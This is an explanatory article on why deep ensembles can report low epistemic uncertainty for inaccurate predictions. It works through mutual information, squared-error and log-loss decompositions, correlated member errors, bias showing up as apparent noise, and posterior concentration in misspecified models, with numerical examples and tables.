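# Why an ensemble can report low epistemic uncertainty for an inaccurate model

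## What an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty measures

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task separately and whose predictions are combined, usually by averaging. The average tends to be more accurate than a single model's prediction. Measuring how much the models disagree on a given input takes little extra computation. Engineers treat this disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and that better data or a better model could reduce. They use it, for instance, to decide when a system should hand a case over to a person.

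When every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their disagreement can be near zero even though the prediction is badly wrong. Disagreement is a proxy for a quantity from Bayesian statistics that nobody can compute exactly for a modern neural network.

### Chance and ignorance

Most of these models make probabilistic predictions. A photo classifier might output 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, while a regression model, which predicts a quantity instead of a category, might output a mean and a variance. One way to check such predictions is to measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability should happen. Log loss scores a single prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms,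 its unit is the nat. A probability of 0.95 for the actual outcome gives a loss of 0.05 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0.

A probability of 0.5 can reflect either randomness or missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili should assign a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because a dictionary would remove it. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even for someone who knows the true process.

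Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful in active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that picking by total uncertainty directs the labelling effort towards inputs that are merely noisy. This leaves less of the budget for examples that would reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty.

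### The posterior, and why nobody can compute it

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about which model is right by considering many candidates. Each candidate starts with a weight, its prior probability, which is how plausible it is before any data are observed. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results to sum to one. The new weights form the posterior.

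Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded so that it lands heads 90% of the time, with a prior weight of one half on each possibility. Three tosses give three heads. A fair coin does that with probability 0.125 and the loaded coin with probability 0.729, so the posterior puts about 0.15 on fair and 0.85 on loaded. The forecast for the next toss averages the candidates by those weights: 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.84 for heads. The general version, for an input x, an outcome y, training data D and model parameters w, is an integral over all parameter settings:

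p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Averaging the candidates' predictions hides how much they differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin of unknown bias. If we know nothing about the bias, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the averaged forecast for heads is 0.5, the same as for a coin known to be fair. The candidate biases are spread widely around that average in the first case and not at all in the second. An ensemble's reported epistemic uncertainty is an attempt to measure that spread.

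For a neural network, each candidate is one complete setting of the weights, so the integral can easily run over millions of dimensions. It has many separate regions of high posterior probability and no closed-form solution. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) approximated it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws exact posterior samples in the limit of a long enough run. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, even though one of their two main networks had only 20 layers and classified the small photographs of the CIFAR benchmarks. They offered the results as a reference for judging methods that need less computation and did not suggest using their approach in practice.

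Methods that need less computation approximate the posterior. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and finds the member closest to the posterior. The Laplace approximation trains one network and puts a Gaussian around the solution, whose width depends on the curvature of the loss there. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of one trained network at prediction time and treats the variation in its outputs as posterior variation. All three methods usually stay near a single solution, which Gillis and Trappenberg give as the reason variational inference and dropout tend to understate epistemic uncertainty.

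### How an ensemble stands in for it

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the much simpler method of training the same network several times from scratch and averaging the predicted probabilities. Each run has its own seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. Everything else, including the data, is the same. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, but performance got worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from.

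The method, now called a deep ensemble, originally used five members by default, and five is still common. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, using five networks instead of one cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, while using ten cut it only to 18.7%. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but note that their advantage over rival methods shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated.

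Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks, and their procedure does not refer to a posterior. Wilson and Izmailov later argued in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that deep ensembles approximate the integral above, often better than methods explicitly called Bayesian. They made the same argument more bluntly in an essay, *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021).

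Their argument treats prediction as numerical integration. The goal is to estimate the integral accurately, and approximating the posterior closely is only one way to do that. Someone who can evaluate only ten to a hundred parameter settings should choose settings in regions with a lot of posterior mass that also correspond to different functions, since two networks that make the same predictions are redundant in the average. Retraining from a new seed does roughly this, because each run ends in a region of low loss, usually a different one from the last. On this view, the ensemble members need not be posterior samples. With so few settings, exact samples could even be a poor choice, because some would duplicate others.

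Wilson and Izmailov supported this with a one-dimensional regression problem, small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to give a near-exact reference prediction. Each added member moved the ensemble's prediction closer to that reference. Extra samples from a variational approximation barely helped, and its uncertainty estimates were far too low between clusters of data.

The essay also addresses the objection that ensembles have no prior. Wilson and Izmailov answer that the usual penalty on large weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. Other critics say that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior. Wilson and Izmailov agree, but reply that the same is true of the Laplace approximation and nearly all variational methods. The original paper claimed that ensembles combine models into something more powerful than any one of them, while Bayesian averaging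 looks for the single best model. Wilson and Izmailov reject this distinction for deep ensembles, because the members all share one architecture and converge on one solution as data accumulate, just as the posterior does.

This is a good argument about the averaged prediction, but it gives less support to treating the members' spread as the posterior's spread. A handful of points that favors variety is not a representative sample, and Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer to their reference than those of standard variational inference but still differed from the reference. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), an ensemble may approximate the posterior decently, provided its members are numerous and varied enough.

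An ensemble's members can be expected to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, where disagreement is needed, because training constrains their predictions near the training examples and hardly at all elsewhere. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* explains that on such inputs each member tends to give an overconfident answer that differs from the others, and the average is less confident than any single member. However, nothing in the training procedure enforces this disagreement.

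### The two formulas

Take regression first. Let each of M members predict a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the ensemble as an equal mixture of these M distributions. The mean of the mixture, μ*, is the average of the μₘ. Its variance is the average squared value minus the square of the mean:

total variance = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

Separating the terms in σ from the terms in μ turns this into a sum of two parts:

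total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The total variance equals the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If five members forecast temperatures of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 4, the mean of the variances is 4, the variance of the means is 2, and the total is 6.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) explain why the parts are called aleatoric and epistemic. Once a network's weights are fixed, any variance left in its prediction comes from noise in the outcome, so the average of that variance over all plausible weights is aleatoric. The variance of the mean predictions across those weights excludes this noise and reflects only uncertainty about which weights are right. That uncertainty is epistemic because more data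 would normally reduce it.

The spread of an ensemble's mean predictions can badly understate the total uncertainty when used alone. On a dataset for predicting the release years of songs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to output a single value each and used the variance of those values as the whole uncertainty. The resulting 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes. Networks that also learned a variance gave intervals close to the right size. This shows that close agreement between networks is a poor guide to the size of their error, but the test does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, because some of the shortfall must come from noise in the data, which the spread isn't meant to cover.

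For classification the usual measure is entropy. With two classes of probability p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it peaks at ln 2, about 0.693 nats, for an even split. The entropy of the members' averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, by the same reasoning as before: with the weights fixed, only noise remains. Subtracting one from the other leaves the epistemic part, which is a mutual information:

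mutual information = H(averaged prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes it as the mutual information between the predicted class and the index of the ensemble member. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its probabilities, the mutual information is how much we learn from the label, on average, about which member produced it. If all members predict alike, we learn nothing. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues scored disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member from the average, which gives the same quantity multiplied by the number of members.

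The measure can do its job. Depeweg and colleagues tested it in active learning, where it equals the information about the weights that a new label should bring. Their models were Bayesian networks with a fitted approximate posterior, not deep ensembles. On a one-dimensional problem with uneven noise, the epistemic part was high where training data were thin, as it should be, and the total uncertainty failed to pick out those places. On a simulated control problem with complicated noise, choosing new data by mutual information led to a test log-likelihood of 1.18 after 150 rounds, against 0.57 when the same kind of model chose by total entropy. (Higher is better.)

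### Three ensembles of five

Suppose five networks each predict whether the same photograph shows a cat or a dog. The table gives three possible sets of predictions, with uncertainties in nats.

| Case | P(cat) from each member | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Mutual information | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.348 | 0.345 | 0.69 |
| B (the animal is a dog) | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.1985 | 0.1981 | 0.0004 | 3.0 |
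| C (the photograph settles the label) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.69 |

Case A is the situation the method is built for. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. The members' own entropies are 0.199, 0.325, 0.693, 0.325 and 0.199, which average 0.348. The difference, 0.345, is the reported epistemic uncertainty. It is high, about half of the total, because two members are fairly sure of a cat and two are fairly sure of a dog. An engineer who sees it has good reason to distrust the prediction and label more pictures like this one.

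In case B, the members' average probability for cat is 0.95, which has an entropy of 0.1985 nats. Their individual entropies average 0.1981 nats, so the mutual information, which is the reported epistemic uncertainty, is about 0.0004 nats. The animal is a dog, so the log loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, about 7,000 times the epistemic uncertainty. If the animal were a cat, the loss would be low, but every other entry in the row would be the same because the formula doesn't use the true label.

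Case C has the same averaged prediction as case A, so it has the same total uncertainty and log loss. But here each member gives 0.5. The average of the members' entropies therefore equals the entropy of their averaged prediction, and the mutual information is exactly 0. The decomposition attributes the whole 0.693 nats to chance, although the photograph is clear and anyone who knows animals could identify the animal.

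Cases B and C are the two forms of the failure. In case B, the reported epistemic uncertainty and the total uncertainty are both low, so no threshold on either will catch the error, and a system that acts on confident predictions will act on this one. The paper that introduced deep ensembles contains an example. It tests an ensemble trained on handwritten digits on images of letters, for which no digit can be the right answer. Adding members raised the entropy on letters overall, so the method helped, but agreement among members was highest on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

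In cases like C, the total uncertainty is high but is classified as "aleatoric". A system that refers uncertain cases to a person would still refer these. The classification is harmful because it implies that more data or a better model would not help. A team that uses epistemic uncertainty to choose which pictures to label next would skip these.

The label in case C would be correct if the photograph were so blurred that cats and dogs looked alike in it. The right prediction would then be 0.5, and the uncertainty would be aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point with two classes that overlap on one measured feature but can be separated once a second feature is available. Their example shows that which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the chosen inputs and model class. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a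 modelling convention, not a property of the data. The five networks can produce the same outputs for a blurred photograph as for a sharp one they cannot classify, and the formula then gives the same result for both.

A different measure of disagreement would not fix this, because the members in case C do not disagree. Critics of mutual information dispute how to convert differences between members into a number. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reviews findings that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators fall to near-random performance when the outcome itself is noisy. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also acknowledges drawbacks, but keeps the measure because it is widespread and has worked in practice. One alternative is the variance of each class probability across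 the members. For P(cat), this variance is 0.145 in case A, 0.00004 in case B and 0 in case C, the same pattern as before. Another is the average divergence between all pairs of members, which is also zero when the members agree.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace computationally demanding engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. It adds that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs. An unfamiliar input therefore raises the uncertainty estimate only if the members' predictions for it differ, which has to be tested in each application. The usefulness of the measure depends on what makes members agree when they are wrong.

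## Why an error shared by all members does not show in their disagreement

When an ensemble predicts a number and is scored by squared error, an exact formula relates the members' disagreement to their accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for small neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), but it holds for any set of predictions, and deriving it takes only school algebra.

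### The identity for squared error

Let y be the true value, let M members predict q₁ to q_M, and let q̄ be the average of their predictions. A member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

qₘ − y = (qₘ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(qₘ − y)² = (qₘ − q̄)² + 2(qₘ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)²

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because q̄ − y is the same for every member and the deviations qₘ − q̄ sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

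(q̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (qₘ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (qₘ − q̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predicted means. An ensemble reports this variance as its epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1. Their squared errors are 9.61, 9.00 and 8.41, which average about 9.0067. The spread is about 0.0067, and the ensemble's squared error is 9. If two members instead predict 7 and 13, their average squared error and their spread are both 9, and their average prediction is exactly right.

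The spread therefore measures the error that averaging removes. The error left in the averaged prediction is shared by all members, so it does not affect the spread.

Krogh and Vedelsby liked the formula because the spread can be computed without labels. They used the spread for active learning on a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. They trained five networks, adding one example at a time, and each time chose the input with the largest spread among 800 random candidates. The networks learned the function better this way than from random examples. In a separate illustration, error and spread rose and fell together quite closely across the inputs.

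Since the ensemble's squared error can't be negative, the spread can never exceed the members' average squared error. A large spread therefore means that the members are making large errors. Krogh and Vedelsby warn that a small spread doesn't mean the errors are small, because strongly biased networks can be expected to learn similar functions and agree even away from the training data.

### Correlated errors

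How much error the members share depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Imagine repeating the whole training process many times with new data and new seeds. Suppose that each member's error averages zero over these repetitions and has variance v, and that any two members' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of M variances v and M(M − 1) covariances rv, divided by M²:

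expected ensemble error = v (r + (1 − r)/M)

The members' own expected squared error is v, so the identity gives the spread by subtraction:

expected spread = v (1 − r)(M − 1)/M

Both are special cases of a decomposition that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996 and that Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, compare with their own more general one. For ten members they give:

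| Correlation r | Expected ensemble error | Expected spread | Independent members with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10v | 0.90v | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.37v | 0.63v | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.64v | 0.36v | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.91v | 0.09v | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, ten networks are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.7. Some correlation is hard to avoid in a deep ensemble because its members train on the same data. An unrepresentative sample pushes all of them in the same direction, even if their seeds are independent.

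The spread depends on both v and r, so different combinations can produce the same spread. For example, ten members have an expected spread of 0.36 whether v = 0.4 and r = 0, v = 1 and r = 0.6, or v = 4 and r = 0.9. The expected ensemble errors in these cases are 0.04, 0.64 and 3.64, respectively. Distinguishing these ensembles requires comparing their predictions with true outcomes.

The argument so far assumed that errors average out to zero over repeated training. If they average b instead, the expected ensemble error rises by b² and the spread does not change. Adding members doesn't reduce the b² term either. Wood and colleagues show that an ensemble built from one family of models, such as a deep ensemble with its single network design, has exactly the bias of its members. An ensemble's bias is lower than its members' average bias only when the members come from families with different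 average predictions.

### The same split for log loss

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, work out the corresponding split of the log loss for language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Let E be the irreducible loss, which even the true probabilities would incur. With L̄ for the members' average loss and L for the ensemble's loss,

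L̄ − E = (L̄ − L) + (L − E)

The left side is the reducible loss of an average member, which for a calibrated model is its epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call L̄ − L the visible part, because combining the members removes it, and L − E the invisible part, because it remains in the ensemble's prediction.

The members' average loss can be split into the ensemble's loss and the gain from combining for any way of combining predictions, but the gain is not always a measure of disagreement. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an animal being a cat rather than a dog. The ordinary average is 0.7. If the animal is a cat, the members' average loss is 0.40 nats and the ensemble's is 0.36, a gain of 0.04. If it is a dog, the losses are 1.50 and 1.20, a gain of 0.29. The gain depends on the label, so the predictions alone do not determine it.

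Geometric averaging removes this dependence. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiates the averages, and rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, the value is √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for the cat and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for the dog. Dividing by their sum, Z = 0.894, gives 0.75 and 0.25. The gain is now 0.11 nats whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

When an ensemble combines its members' predictions by a normalized geometric mean, its log probability for any outcome exceeds the members' average log probability by −ln Z, where Z is the normalizing constant. Z depends only on the members' predictions. It equals 1 when they are identical and is smaller otherwise. Because −ln Z is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the combined prediction and the members, it measures their disagreement, as the variance of the means does for squared error.

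The five networks described earlier gave "cat" an average probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a dog. The average member's loss is 3.0 nats, all of which is reducible if the photograph determines the label. With geometric averaging, the members' disagreement accounts for only 0.0004 nats of that loss, or less than 0.1%.

Mutual information is nearly equal to −ln Z when the members' predictions are close together. Members can all miss the same information even if they are well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a language model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. This model is perfectly calibrated, but an ensemble of such models would agree completely, so the decomposition would attribute to chance all the uncertainty they could have removed by using the context.

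Wood and colleagues derive similar identities for a broad family of losses, each with its own averaging rule. They prove that right-or-wrong scoring has no such identity, because the effect of disagreement depends on the label however the members are combined. Suppose three classifiers vote and one dissents. For the same disagreement, voting cuts the error from an average of one third to zero if the majority is right, but raises it from two thirds to one if the majority is wrong.

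### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

The identities show that shared error does not affect the spread, but they do not explain where the error comes from. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources and argue that existing methods measure only some of them.

| Source | What it is | Does a deep ensemble's spread include it? |
|---|---|---|
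| Approximation error | The gap between the truth and the best model in the chosen class | No |
| Estimation bias | The gap between the best model in the class and the average result of training | No |
| Data uncertainty | Variation between models trained on different samples of data | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Variation between training runs on the same data, for instance from different seeds | Yes |
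| Distributional uncertainty | A shift between the training data and the data met in use | Only where it makes the members differ |

Approximation error is nonzero when the model class is misspecified, that is, when it does not contain the truth. A method's bias consists of approximation error and estimation bias, while its variance consists of data and procedural uncertainty. The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty.

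Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on a one-dimensional regression problem with a known answer. The true function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), for x between 0 and 1, and the noise has variance x⁴. The function oscillates rapidly below x = 0.4, where there is almost no noise, and is a simple curve above it, where there is a lot of noise. A good method should report high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty below 0.4, and the reverse above it.

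Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units and predicted both a mean and a variance. On the left, the deep ensemble's average prediction missed the oscillations, which the paper attributes to regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). But the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed low there, and the aleatoric estimate was far above the true noise. The ensemble thus misclassified model error as noise in the region where more data would have helped most.

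Increasing the training set from 50 points to 100 and then 500 reduced the spread each time, but the aleatoric estimate on the left remained too high. With 100 points, the spread averaged 0.007 over the test inputs. The average bias was 0.147, which squares to about 0.022, or about three times the spread.

The deep ensemble's spread left out most of the variance as well as the bias. To get a reference value, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets of the same size and trained ten networks on each. The variance across these 200 networks was 0.041, about six times the deep ensemble's estimate.

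A repeat of the comparison used New York taxi trips, with the task of predicting trip duration from 14 inputs. The training set of 1.2 million trips was large enough to split into 100 separate samples, with five networks trained on each. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data reported less variance than this reference for about 80% of test trips. The average shortfall was 0.0083, compared with 0.0129 in the synthetic problem.

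### How bias turns into apparent noise

The inflated aleatoric estimate follows from the way networks learn a variance. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, give the derivation. For a predicted mean μ and variance s², the standard training loss on an outcome y is, up to a constant,

(y − μ)²/(2s²) + ½ ln s²

A larger s² makes the first term smaller and the second larger. With μ held fixed, setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero shows that the best s² is the average of (y − μ)². The outcome y is the true mean f plus noise, and the noise averages zero, so the cross term drops out again:

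expected learned variance = noise variance + (f − μ)²

The learned variance includes any error in the predicted mean. This is reasonable for a network trained only to estimate how far outcomes will fall from its prediction, since it cannot distinguish scatter caused by noise from scatter caused by its own poor fit. But the decomposition labels all of that variance "aleatoric", including the part caused by poor fit.

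The three members predicted 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 for a true mean of 10. If the noise variance is 1 and each member has learned the variance that minimises its loss, the learned variances are 10.61, 10.00 and 9.41. The ensemble then reports an aleatoric uncertainty of about 10 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.0067. The correct figures are 1 for the noise and 9 for the reducible error. The total is about right, so comparing it with held-out outcomes would not reveal that the split is wrong.

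Chen and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, observed this with another synthetic curve, whose true noise variance averaged 3.09. They compared a deep ensemble with two other methods, including Bayes by Backprop, a form of variational inference. With only 100 training points, Bayes by Backprop underestimated the last peak of the curve. Its epistemic estimate averaged 0.44, the lowest of the three methods, while the squared error of its mean prediction was 8.88, about 20 times as large. Its aleatoric estimate was 11.10, near the sum of the true noise variance and the squared error.

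With 1,000 training points, the squared error fell to 0.10 and the aleatoric estimate to 3.27, so more data removed most of an uncertainty that the method had classed as irreducible. The deep ensemble was much more accurate with 100 points, with a squared error of 0.33 and an aleatoric estimate of 3.33. The amount of bias to absorb depends on the method and the problem.

For the predicted variance to absorb an error, there must also be training data near the input, because the network learns the variance from its errors on that data. Chen and Yu trained on inputs from 0 to 10 and tested on inputs from 10 to 15. The predictions of all three methods kept falling where the true curve turned upward. The members disagreed more than before, but even the total uncertainty was far too low, so the 90% prediction intervals contained only 30% to 35% of the outcomes.

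A network that fits its training data too closely would have the same problem, since its errors on those data are too small to learn from. This may explain why, on data from a real wind turbine in the same paper, the deep ensemble's average aleatoric estimate more than doubled when the ensemble was trained on all the records instead of 10% of them. The estimate rose even though the predictions became more accurate, whereas absorbed bias would have made it fall.

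The taxi data are weak evidence on this point. The deep ensemble's average aleatoric estimate was 0.1222, close to the reference value of 0.1218, though Jiménez and colleagues found larger gaps where the bias was high. Their reference came from networks of the same kind trained on the full dataset. If those networks had their own bias, their aleatoric estimates would have absorbed it too, and the comparison would not show it.

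The estimate is hard to correct because the true mean is unknown. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that estimates the noise in each training example, but they show that it still overestimates the noise variance. In the simplest case, the method removes only the part of the error that is constant across the dataset.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

Jiménez and colleagues recommend that people who work on safety-critical systems check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treat a reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. This reading seems safe because the reported number leaves out several sources of error. In one sense the bound is guaranteed, since the identity implies that the spread cannot exceed the members' average squared error around the true mean.

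But a system normally acts on the averaged prediction, and the spread can exceed that prediction's error. If two members predict 7 and 13 and the truth is 10, the spread is 9 and the ensemble error is zero. In the table for ten members, the expected spread exceeds the expected ensemble error whenever the correlation is below about 0.44.

In Chen and Yu's synthetic test, the deep ensemble's spread was smaller than its squared error with 500 and 1,000 training points. With 100 points, the average spread was larger than the error, 0.63 against 0.33, but it varied so much between the five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.92, that one or two of them may account for the result. Monte Carlo DropConnect, which makes varied predictions by switching off random connections in one network, gave too large a spread at every training size, for example 0.37 against an error of 0.12 with 1,000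 points.

Jiménez and colleagues report more extreme cases. On their synthetic problem with 100 points, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a variance of 2.1 and the Laplace approximation gave 4.2. The reference variance was 0.041, and the squared biases were about 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. They attribute the high variances to the methods failing to learn the function from so little data. On the taxi data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a variance about nine times the reference.

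So the advice is correct for a member picked at random but can be wrong for the ensemble, whose averaged prediction may be more accurate than a high spread suggests. The advice is still useful to someone worried about missed errors, because the actual error can exceed the spread by any amount.

### Whether a more expressive network would remove the bias

Some researchers attribute the whole problem to models that are too simple. In *JUCAL*, which proposes a way to recalibrate ensembles, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) accept that an ensemble of linear models on a highly nonlinear problem would count its approximation error as aleatoric uncertainty. But they argue that the inconsistency "vanishes when sufficiently expressive models are chosen". They cite the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function on a bounded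 region as closely as desired.

The theorem addresses approximation error, which Jiménez and colleagues agree vanishes for many kinds of deep network. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a limited dataset will find them. Estimation bias is the gap between the best available network and the one that training typically produces, and it can be large even when the model class contains the truth.

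Their synthetic problem illustrates this. The function completes about six oscillations between x = 0 and x = 0.1, but their input distribution places only about 3 out of 100 training points in that interval. No network, whatever its size, can work out six oscillations from three points. Ideally, the members would fill the gaps in many different ways, and the resulting spread would indicate high epistemic uncertainty. The spread there was low, so the members appear to have filled the gaps in similar ways.

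Regularisation makes this more likely. It limits how strongly a network responds to accidental features of its training data, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early. This usually makes predictions more accurate, because variance falls by more than bias rises. But an ensemble reports only variance, so stronger regularisation lowers the reported epistemic uncertainty while increasing the unreported bias.

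Heiss and colleagues concede much of this elsewhere in the same paper, writing that deep ensembles with too much regularisation usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. The remaining disagreement is about how often this matters. Expressive networks with plenty of data around every input should have little bias, as the later rows of Chen and Yu's results suggest. Where data are scarce, using larger networks lets the members represent the true function but gives them no new evidence of what it is.

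## Why even an exact posterior can be confident and wrong

Even an exact Bayesian posterior can have almost no spread around a prediction that is far from the truth. Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the models in the chosen class, and that distribution usually narrows as data accumulate, whether or not any of those models is right. A deep ensemble is at best a rough approximation of a posterior, but the approximation is not the only possible cause of its failures, so more computing power alone may not fix them.

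### Where the posterior ends up

If the model class does not contain the true distribution, the posterior normally concentrates around the model closest to that distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, and it is zero only if the two are the same.

The earlier coin was assumed to be either fair or loaded to land heads 90% of the time. If it actually lands heads 75% of the time, the average log loss per toss is 0.131 nats higher under the fair candidate than under the true probability, and 0.092 nats higher under the loaded one. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so on a logarithmic scale the difference of about 0.038 nats adds up toss by toss. After 10,000 tosses with 7,500 heads, the odds in favor of the loaded candidate are about 10^167 to one. The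 posterior then has no measurable spread, but its forecast for heads on the next toss is 0.9 when it should be 0.75.

Several models can be equally close to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain more than one model, and that it need not converge within that set. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example. The candidates are coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and the actual coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds for the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails usually differ by more than 25, giving odds of more than 4^25, or about 10^15, to one. The posterior then puts nearly all its weight on one of two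 equally wrong candidates, and which one depends on chance.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that when a single model is closest to the truth, the posterior concentrates around it. The main conditions are that the prior puts enough weight near that model and that the class of models is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the usual smoothness assumptions for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameters. Neural networks do not have that property, so these theorems can guide what we expect of their posteriors but don't guarantee it.

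Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, in a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Four times as much data therefore halves the width, but it doesn't change the distance between the closest model and the truth.

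### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relationship is y = x² plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the inputs x are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model is a straight line, y = a + bx, plus normal noise of unknown standard deviation s. With thousands of observations, any reasonable prior over a, b and s gives nearly the same posterior.

The curve is symmetric, so the best slope is 0. The best height is the average of x², which is 1/3. The best s² is the average squared distance between the outcomes and this line, which consists of 0.01 from the noise and 4/45, or 0.089, from the misfit. That gives s² = 0.099 and s = 0.31, about three times the true noise. The posterior standard deviation of the line's height at x = 0 is roughly s/√n:

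| Observations | Posterior standard deviation at x = 0 | Error at x = 0 | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.0031 | 0.33 | 106 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00031 | 0.33 | 1,060 |

The class contains lines that are exactly right at x = 0, such as the horizontal line at height 0. But that line fits the data at other inputs worse than the line at 1/3 does, and its log-likelihood is lower by an average of about 0.38 nats per observation. After 100 observations, the typical odds against it are about 10^16 to one.

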